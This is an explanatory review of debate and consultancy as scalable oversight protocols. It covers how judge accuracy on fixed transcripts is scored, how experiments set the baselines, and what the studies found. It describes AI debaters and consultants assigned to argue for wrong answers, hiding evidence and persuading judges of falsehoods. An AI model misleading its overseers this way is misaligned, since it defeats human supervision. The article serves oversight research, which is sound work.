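# Judge accuracy on fixed debate and consultancy transcripts: what it shows about an oversight protocol and what it leaves unmeasured

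## How is a judge's accuracy on fixed debate transcripts measured?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor. Developers shape language models largely through feedback. People or another model rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind of output more common. When people do the rating, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't do this, training produces models that sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. Human feedback can keep serving its purpose only if it stays accurate even after AIs overtake human experts, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with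 weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

Debate and consultancy are two protocols (fixed rules of interaction) meant to help a weak supervisor oversee a strong model. In debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still defines consultancy this way. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline, to see what the opponent in a debate contributes. Under both protocols, the judge then picks an answer, and researchers usually measure how often that answer is correct.

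### Debate as a game for training AIs

Debate did not begin as a reading aid for judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game on which to train AIs, on the grounds that it is hard to repair a system's incentives after training. The simplest form runs as follows:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
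3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, for instance by asking which agent said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them to win more often.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever would defeat the other's answer.

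The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and self-play (training a model against copies of itself) should move them towards that strategy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early account of the idea, adds that training must converge to an equilibrium (a state in which neither copy gains by changing its strategy alone) where both copies are trying to help the user. Agents choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer without a debate.

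The mathematical case for the game likewise concerns agents that play optimally. Suppose one agent, Alice, announces how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can test a single number but cannot count that far. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after about thirty splits they are arguing over one number, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues prove a general version: with optimal play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy for human judges, not a guarantee. If Bob points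 to a half whose count is correct, the judge will not find the error in Alice's total, so the theorem does not cover debates in which Bob plays badly.

In their own small experiment, two programs disputed which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. The researchers decided in advance which program was honest and which lied, a departure from the game that later became standard. They reasoned that if honesty beats any liar, an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. The classifier stayed fixed throughout, but the players searched thousands of possible continuations for the pixels most likely to win with that judge. Most later experiments have no search as thorough.

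### The standard experiment

Experiments with language models have usually followed the same outline, from Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) to Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Experimenters start with questions whose answers they already know, so that they can score the judge, and give each question one correct and one wrong candidate answer. Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset about long stories. They kept questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of those given 45 seconds to look at the text had. In QuALITY, the wrong answer is the option that annotators found most tempting. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine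 datasets and generally picked the wrong answer at random, while Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies.

The experimenters also need a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and the quotations the debaters chose to include, each marked to show whether it really appeared in the text. Kenton and colleagues did the same on three of their nine tasks. On the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was weaker only because it was a less capable model. Carro and colleagues also relied on a capability gap. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant, and lay people and less capable models as judges.

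In the assigned version of debate, the experimenter then gives one debater the correct answer and the other the wrong one. Both debaters are normally copies of the same model, with near-identical prompts. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because models trained to be honest then tend to concede. If the debater with the wrong answer always conceded, the judge would score 100% and the experiment would be worthless.

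The debate runs for a fixed number of rounds, typically three. In each round both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, so neither gets the last word. Some experiments let them speak in turn instead. Khan and colleagues capped each debater at 150 words a round and each consultant at 300, so a full transcript holds at most 900 words under either protocol. This keeps a judge's preference for long arguments from giving either protocol an advantage. The experimenters store the transcript, and a judge reads it and picks an answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's pick matches the known answer.

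### Keeping the odds even

A judge who guesses at random between two answers will be right half the time, and the experimenters have to make sure that no shortcut is more accurate than that.

Khan and colleagues found that model judges often favour an answer because of its position, picking A over B even after the two answers have swapped places. If the correct answer always came first, a judge that favours A would seem more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues therefore had the model judges read each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, so that a judge that always picks A is right once and wrong once. Carro and colleagues similarly used both orders, which gave them 200 debates from 100 items. Using both orders may be unnecessary for measuring mean accuracy, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the mean when they instead placed the correct answer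 at random, which takes half as many verdicts.

A judge in consultancy can take the shortcut of believing the consultant. A capable model that argues for what it believes will usually be arguing for the truth, so the fact that it argues for A is evidence for A. To remove that evidence, Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer. For the same reason, Michael and colleagues had assigned the consultant's side at random, with equal chances. The judge therefore starts with even odds that the consultant is right, just as a debate judge starts with even odds between the two debaters. Researchers call this a 50/50 prior. A judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50% when each question appears once with each side.

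Michael and colleagues had a second motive for the even split. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, so they deliberately built in the dishonesty that training might produce, though they acknowledged that a real RLHF model may be right more than half the time. Other researchers object that this makes consultancy too easy to beat, and prefer open versions, in which the AI chooses its side. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater chooses its side and the other must take the opposite one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further by having a proposer write its own solution and a critic agree or disagree with it, after which the judge marks the solution right or wrong.

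### From verdicts to a percentage

Let $N$ be the number of questions and $T$ the number of transcripts per question. Let $c_i$ be the correct answer to question $i$, and $J(\tau_{it})$ the answer that the judge picks after reading transcript $t$ on that question. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{J(\tau_{it}) = c_i\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. For debate, the transcripts on one question are usually the two orders. For consultancy, they are the two assignments of the consultant.

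Take two questions in consultancy, each run for both answers, which makes four transcripts:

| Question | Consultant argues for | Judge picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct answer | correct answer | 1 |
| 1 | wrong answer | wrong answer | 0 |
| 2 | correct answer | correct answer | 1 |
| 2 | wrong answer | correct answer | 1 |

Question 1 averages 0.5 and question 2 averages 1, so accuracy is 75%. Khan and colleagues instead average the judge's accuracy with consultants who are right (here 100%) and with consultants who are wrong (here 50%), which gives the same number. A suspicious judge who rejected both wrong consultants and one of the right ones would also score 75%. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants would show the difference between these two judges, which the average does not.

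Human judges in these studies usually report how confident they are, but the accuracy calculation doesn't include this either, so a correct verdict at 55% confidence counts as much as one at 95%.

A judge's results on two transcripts of the same question are correlated, since an easy question is easy both times. Kenton and colleagues therefore average the judge's accuracy over each pair of transcripts and compute their error bars over questions. With 128 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the 95% interval can reach about 7.5 points on either side, so a difference of a few points between protocols on a single task could easily be noise. Pooling several tasks narrows the interval.

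### Two meanings of "static"

Khan and colleagues call a protocol static when the human judge receives a finished transcript and only gives a verdict. In an interactive protocol, the judge comments or asks questions after each round and the models reply. Even static consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, so GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions while the transcript is being generated, and a human judge reads it afterwards.

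In a wider sense, debaters are "static" if no verdict ever changes how they argue the next time. Interactive consultancy is static only in this sense. The judge's question after round one affects what the consultant writes in round two, but the consultant starts the next case with the same weights and instructions, whether or not it fooled the judge. From here on, "static" has the wider meaning, and static judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on transcripts from debaters that nobody updates in response to the judge.

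Some well-known experiments fit this definition only loosely. In the study by Michael and colleagues, most of the debaters were people, many from a university debate team. They could see the judge's current probabilities during the debate, learned the correct answer afterwards, and competed on a leaderboard over several months. They could therefore have learned what persuades a judge, so their debates are only loosely static. In the main tests by Khan and colleagues, the debaters learned nothing, but a model standing in for the judge picked each argument as the best of sixteen attempts, so the transcripts had already been selected for persuasiveness.

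### Why researchers chose this measure

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls scoring the judge the "straightforward and naive" way to evaluate a protocol. Much of the method's appeal is practical, since it requires no training run. Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols, including direct answers without any debate, on nine tasks with about five million calls to existing models. They used models instead of people as judges to cut costs and iterate faster.

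Stored transcripts can also be reused. Khan and colleagues gave identical transcripts on 400 questions to several model judges, so any difference in accuracy came from the judges, not the arguments. Human judges chose wrongly in 161 of 953 cases, and Khan and colleagues could go back and read each of these to find out why. Kenton and colleagues reused existing transcripts for their open versions, selecting those in which the assigned side happened to match the answer the model gives when asked directly.

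Perhaps the strongest reason to use a fixed set of transcripts is that it is small enough for human judges to read. Training may need verdicts on far more debates than people have time for, and Irving and colleagues expected that a model would have to learn to predict most of the human verdicts. The final human test by Khan and colleagues used 47 questions, but their human study as a whole still took over a thousand hours of annotators' time. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 participants. A fixed set also lets different protocols share the same questions, a similar amount of text and the same 50% chance level, so their scores can be compared on one scale.

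Kenton and colleagues also thought it sensible to measure judge accuracy before training the debaters. They write that the theory of debate promises accurate supervision only once debaters trained on the judge's signal have converged, and they describe accuracy without training as a proxy for how useful that signal would be. Elasky and colleagues, who also measured verdicts without training on them, warn that better verdicts do not guarantee a better model after training.

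## What have experiments with this design found?

Published results for debate range from gains of nearly 30 percentage points over an unaided judge to losses of about 25. The largest gains come from experiments in which the debaters could read a text and the judge couldn't.

### When the judge cannot read the source

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two experiments, which used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long stories, and had people as both debaters and judges. Kenton and colleagues report that neither the one-turn debates in the first experiment nor the two-turn debates in the second significantly improved the judges' accuracy. A year later Michael and colleagues found that debate did help. They used the same QuALITY questions, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reports a later experiment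 with trained debaters.

The two sets of debates differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference changed the result. Carro and colleagues describe the 2022 debates as short and without full access to the information, whereas the 2023 debaters had the whole story. The debaters' skill probably mattered too. Kenton and colleagues report that debate no longer helped when Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4.

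Judges also did better with human debate than with human consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the sentence that refutes a wrong answer. A consultant defending that answer can leave the sentence out, and a judge who hasn't read the story won't know to ask for it.

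Khan and colleagues then got good results with language models as debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. They used both models and people as judges. For the human study, they trained 30 annotators and kept the 21 who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They avoided selecting annotators for accuracy because a real overseer would have no answer key to check them against.

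| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The human figure in the last column comes from QuALITY's annotators. For the model judge, debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing without the story and reading it, while consultancy closed less than a sixth. Human judges came close to the accuracy of someone who had read the story.

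Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate or less. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament. Each was one of four language models, with various methods of selecting or revising its arguments. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches, and the researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of the first is

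$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

so a debater rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten debates for every one it loses. Computing this rating requires no answer key. The researchers then used the key to give each debater two further ratings, one for debates in which it defended the correct answer and one for debates in which it defended the wrong one.

Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and the advantage grew with the debater's overall rating. Khan and colleagues also had copies of the same debater argue against each other on a separate set of questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and those defending the wrong answer gained more than those defending the correct one.

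This is probably the best-known evidence for Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it ran on. A more capable model is likely to be better at finding the decisive passage as well as at arguing, so better reading may explain some of the relationship. The effect of selecting harder for persuasion while holding the model fixed is a separate question.

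### When the judge sees what the debaters see

Debaters can help a judge who can't read the story by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this limit on the judge is artificial, and that future AIs will probably surpass their overseers in reasoning and knowledge too. In six of their nine tasks, they therefore hid nothing from the judge. These tasks covered mathematics and coding, formal logic, college-level knowledge, hard science questions, questions written to elicit common falsehoods, and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main debater. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could handle images.

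Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but it compared less favourably with a judge answering alone. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat a judge answering alone without the article but not one answering alone with it. On the other tasks, even three rounds of debate gave at best a small advantage over the judge's own answer, including when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Khan and colleagues found something similar in some limited tests outside QuALITY, where debate did no better than direct answering when the judge and debaters were the same model and had the same information.

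Like Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. They tested a range of tasks and found a smaller effect, and choosing each argument as the best of several attempts made little difference. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on Kenton and colleagues' study and used one of the same tasks, TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit falsehoods. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' capability made no visible difference. So the relationship between debater strength and judge accuracy is clearest where debaters can read a text hidden from the judge.

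Kenton and colleagues got their more encouraging result from the open versions, in which the AI picks its side. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant just as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Training on such verdicts would reward the model's existing mistakes as readily as its correct answers. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate sided slightly less often with an AI that had chosen correctly, but they were much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly.

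### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues listed another limitation of their work, that their judges began each debate with no strong view of the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who did. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. The judges rated claims from a pool of 121 as true or false, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. The researchers gave GPT-4o reference sources to cite, so the judges weren't quite on an equal footing with the debaters, and the study falls somewhere between the hidden-text experiments and the others.

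Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved under both protocols, and the 4.7-point difference between the protocols could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for consultants who were right and those who were wrong. When their subgroups are combined, judges were correct about 84% of the time after hearing a consultant defend the truth and about 37% of the time after hearing one defend a falsehood. Judges who started with the correct answer and then heard a consultant argue against it kept that answer only about half the time.

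Judges also had a better sense of when they were right after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. When Rahman and colleagues used models as judges, a model with no special instructions scored 69.8% with debate, almost the same as human judges. Models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%.

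### Which pairings of debater and judge gain

By 2026 researchers were looking for the point at which debate stops working, as Tan and co-authors did in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026). Elasky and colleagues looked for a measurable predictor of whether a given judge would benefit from debate.

The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The critic commits to agreeing or disagreeing with the proposer's solution before either of them argues, and both then write two speeches for the judge. Programs are checked against hidden tests, and puzzle answers must exactly match the solution grid. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

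Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, when a critic joins. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

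| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change with debate (95% interval) | Judge checks for itself: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% / 100% |
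| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% / 53% |

Three pairings gained a lot, and two showed no detectable gain. The experiment could have missed gains of up to about three points for gpt-oss and five points for the smaller Qwen pairing.

In the three successful pairings, debate mainly reduced false positives. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. A critic can give an input on which the program fails, or show that the proposed rule doesn't fit one of the grids, and the judge can check either claim. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it tended to reject solutions when it saw them without any argument. Adding only the critic's opening statement made it accept correct solutions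 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones about 8 points more often.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the others. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and practically no better (0.7 points) in the smaller Qwen pairing. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage does not predict whether debate will help.

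The other condition is that the judge must treat what the critic writes as a claim to check. When the gpt-oss judge read only the proposer's side, it worked through the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts. When it also read a critic's, it did so in 31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the two sides had written. These rates come from samples of 51 to 89 transcripts and are uncertain by 10 to 13 points, which is much too little to explain the drop.

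The first condition seems better supported than the second. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, but a judge who copied a better critic without checking anything would do the same. Showing whether checking is necessary for the gain would require a judge who failed to check a clearly superior critic. The experiment had no such judge, because both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, not a law.

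In another test that bears on the first condition, they gave the stored transcripts of the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debater. The score with debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, while the score with consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The benefit of debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic. A simpler judge prompt also reduced the benefit, to 7.3 points with the original judge and to 1.9 points with the stronger one, too small to distinguish from zero.

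Adding a second consultant didn't help judges the way adding a critic did. When two consultants each defended their own solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did worse. More rounds of debate didn't help either. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw only the critic's opening statement or the full debate.

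The experiment behind this last result may not test debate at all, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and nobody has to defend a falsehood. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the work, a reader objected that the format was a grader with some extra structure, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial. The finding that one critique is enough applies to critics who are trying to be right, and rebuttals may matter more when the critic has a reason to mislead.

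In an earlier attempt by two of the same researchers, a faulty answer key produced a misleading result. They used BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. Judges endorsed programs marked wrong 90% of the time after debate, against 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to the tests used to mark the programs. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test only passes programs that return nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs and the judge approved them, but the approval was scored as an error. When Elasky and colleagues had models review all 1,140 tasks, the models flagged problems in 57% of them.

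### People and models judging the same kind of debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues returned to assigned debate and compared human judges with model judges. They asked every judge to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, showed them a debate or a consultancy, and then asked again. Each person judged only one item. Of the 507 participants in their five experiments, 92 read a debate and answered the same question again, and 80 took part in consultancy.

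Accuracy with debate rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and nearly equal numbers of people switched each way. Consultancy still raised average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 points for debate.

These human results are less secure than the headline improvement suggests. The debate group happened to start well below 50%. It finished with 53 correct verdicts out of 92, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have ended no better than chance. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. The evidence for debate is in how people changed their minds, where the difference between 19 and 4 is fairly convincing. Combining judges helped further. When Carro and colleagues put people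 who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

The model judges began from a very different position. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of them already knew the answers:

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
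| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly gained. Gemma, a small open model, lost almost 25 points and ended near chance. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy after consultancy too, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage for that model. The study's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too strong given GPT-5.2's gain. Most of these models were still far more accurate after the debate than the people were. For these questions, Gemini 3 Flash would be a better supervisor than a lay judge, with or without a debate.

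Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a true general belief about the technology and others a false one, so that some would start out wrong. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human judges and improved from 50.3% to 60.1% overall. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from their assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

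### Why the results differ

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn something the judge already believes. This explains much of the disagreement between experiments. In the QuALITY experiments, the judge did not have the story, and the debaters could supply verified quotations from it. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judge could see everything but had missed the error until the critic pointed it out. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, most of the uninstructed models already had nearly everything they needed.

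On this view, hiding a text from the judge is the most reliable way so far to create a useful gap between debaters and judge, because it guarantees that the debaters know something relevant. Using a stronger model as the debater doesn't guarantee this, since the model may be better in general without being better at spotting mistakes in the solutions at hand. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the critic's performance with the judge's on the intended task before relying on debate.

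The gap between judge and debater can also be too wide. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results, in which Gemma was too weak to follow the arguments and Claude Sonnet 4 was perhaps too close to the debater. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds some support from a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this format improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by about 3%. The researchers' explanation is that a weak judge can check an agreed line of reasoning more easily than it can decide between two skilled opponents.

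Human judges don't fit this pattern well. They were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than most of the model judges were, yet they improved. But people differ from models in more than capability, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly. If so, models trained as debate judges might benefit where these did not.

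Debate's advantage over consultancy is more consistent than its advantage over an unaided judge. The exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4 in Carro's experiment and the two pairings in which the critic was no better than the judge. Part of the advantage over consultancy may come from making the consultant defend wrong answers half the time.

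## How much of the result depends on the baseline and the scoring rule?

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 75% of the time after hearing both sides of a debate. After hearing a single consultant, the same judge is correct 85% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 45% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy with a consultant is 65%, ten points below debate. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 81%, six points above debate, even though the judge behaves the same way in both cases.

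These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why debate's advantage over assigned consultancy is hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the result shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They think this is worth knowing but doesn't help anyone find the best protocol.

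The problem also shows up in real data. Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the AI argued for its own preferred answer, which was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. In these cases, debate lost its lead in overall accuracy. Judges did better with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-article questions, and open debate at best matched open consultancy on the rest. However, judges in open debate still caught more of the AI's mistakes.

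### What each baseline isolates

| What the judge gets instead of a debate | What could explain a better score with debate |
|---|---|
| No advice | Anything the debaters supply, including facts that one adviser could have given |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | Always hearing the correct side, comparing the two sides, or the debaters' replies |
| One consultant who picks its own answer | Whatever an opponent adds to the model's preferred answer |
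| Two consultants for opposite answers, who never reply to each other | The replies, or arguments written with an opponent in mind |

Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who get no advice tests whether the AI helps at all. This test is too easy when the judge can't read the source, since a single relevant quotation might help as much as a debate. It is harder when the judge sees everything the debaters see, and debate has had much less success on those tasks.

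With human judges, researchers can ask for an answer before the debate and use it as the baseline. Carro and colleagues did this, and also arranged for about half their judges to start with a true general belief about the technology and half with a false one. Comparing final scores can give a very different result from comparing improvements. In Carro's experiment, debate judges finished 8.9 points ahead of consultancy judges but improved by 18.8 points more, because they had started about 10 points behind. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more average ones. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the starting scores were closer, and debate led by a similar amount on both measures, 10.1 points on final scores and 8.3 on improvement.

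In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with a version in which the AI picks its side. The consultant is also trained to choose and justify an answer, and its reward is the judge's stated probability that the answer is correct. After training, the user takes the consultant's choice as the answer. If the best argument for the correct answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, and the consultant can tell, even a consultant trained purely to persuade gets the highest reward by choosing correctly.

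Roger uses a toy model to show that consultancy can beat debate when the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. In the model, correct arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is mostly random, so a judge who compares two arguments is right only slightly more than half the time. The consultant can't predict the randomness, so it does best by always choosing the correct answer, whose arguments are more convincing on average. The model assumes that seeing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic.

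Most experiments with open consultancy are less demanding than this. Kenton and colleagues used consultants not trained to persuade, and they scored the judge's verdict, not the consultant's choice. In an online discussion of the results, Roger commented that open consultancy is a way of extracting what a model believes, and that it isn't surprising if it fails to catch the model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues defended scoring the verdict, saying they wanted to know what feedback a consultant would receive in training.

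Using two consultants, one for each answer, gives the judge both sides without a debate. The judge can either consider each argument separately, with the experimenter averaging the two resulting probabilities, or read both together. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that reading them together was the strongest baseline in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Reading both together is almost the same as a debate in which each side makes one speech and both speak at once, so the two methods are likely to differ only in longer exchanges or after training.

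Elasky and colleagues used two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own solution. This controls for the extra computation that a debate uses, but the judge may not hear an opposing view, because both consultants could defend the same answer.

The judge's prompt can also weaken an otherwise fair baseline. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to work through an example, and to follow two other rules about the standard of proof. When they removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the score rose by 8.2 points with open consultancy but only 1.4 with debate. About half of debate's 14-point advantage in that pairing therefore came from instructions that mainly hurt the judge when there was no critic.

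### Why experimenters assign the side anyway

The main defence of assigned consultancy, given by Michael and colleagues, is that it models a worst case of training on human approval. In this case, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, human feedback can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't train a model to favour correct answers. Current models are right much more often than such a model would be on questions that people can check, but this may not hold for questions that people can't check.

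One of the researchers behind the original experiments gave a more practical defence of assigned consultancy in the comments on *Open consultancy*. The researcher said they wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each protocol, and never intended assigned consultancy as a way to answer real questions. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, but can't do this with two debaters assigned opposite answers. The researcher suggested comparing open consultancy with a debate in which training also shapes the choice of answer. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for people trying to make debate work, but still preferred to compare debate with the best available alternative when deciding how to use an untrusted expert.

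Khan, who led the QuALITY experiments with language models, questioned whether the truth is more convincing in consultancy. An expert can argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either argument. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. If the wrong argument is more convincing, a consultant that is free to choose its side can be wrong every time, while one assigned a random side is still right half the time. Roger concedes this in the post, but points out that anyone who knew this about a question could toss a coin and be right just as often.

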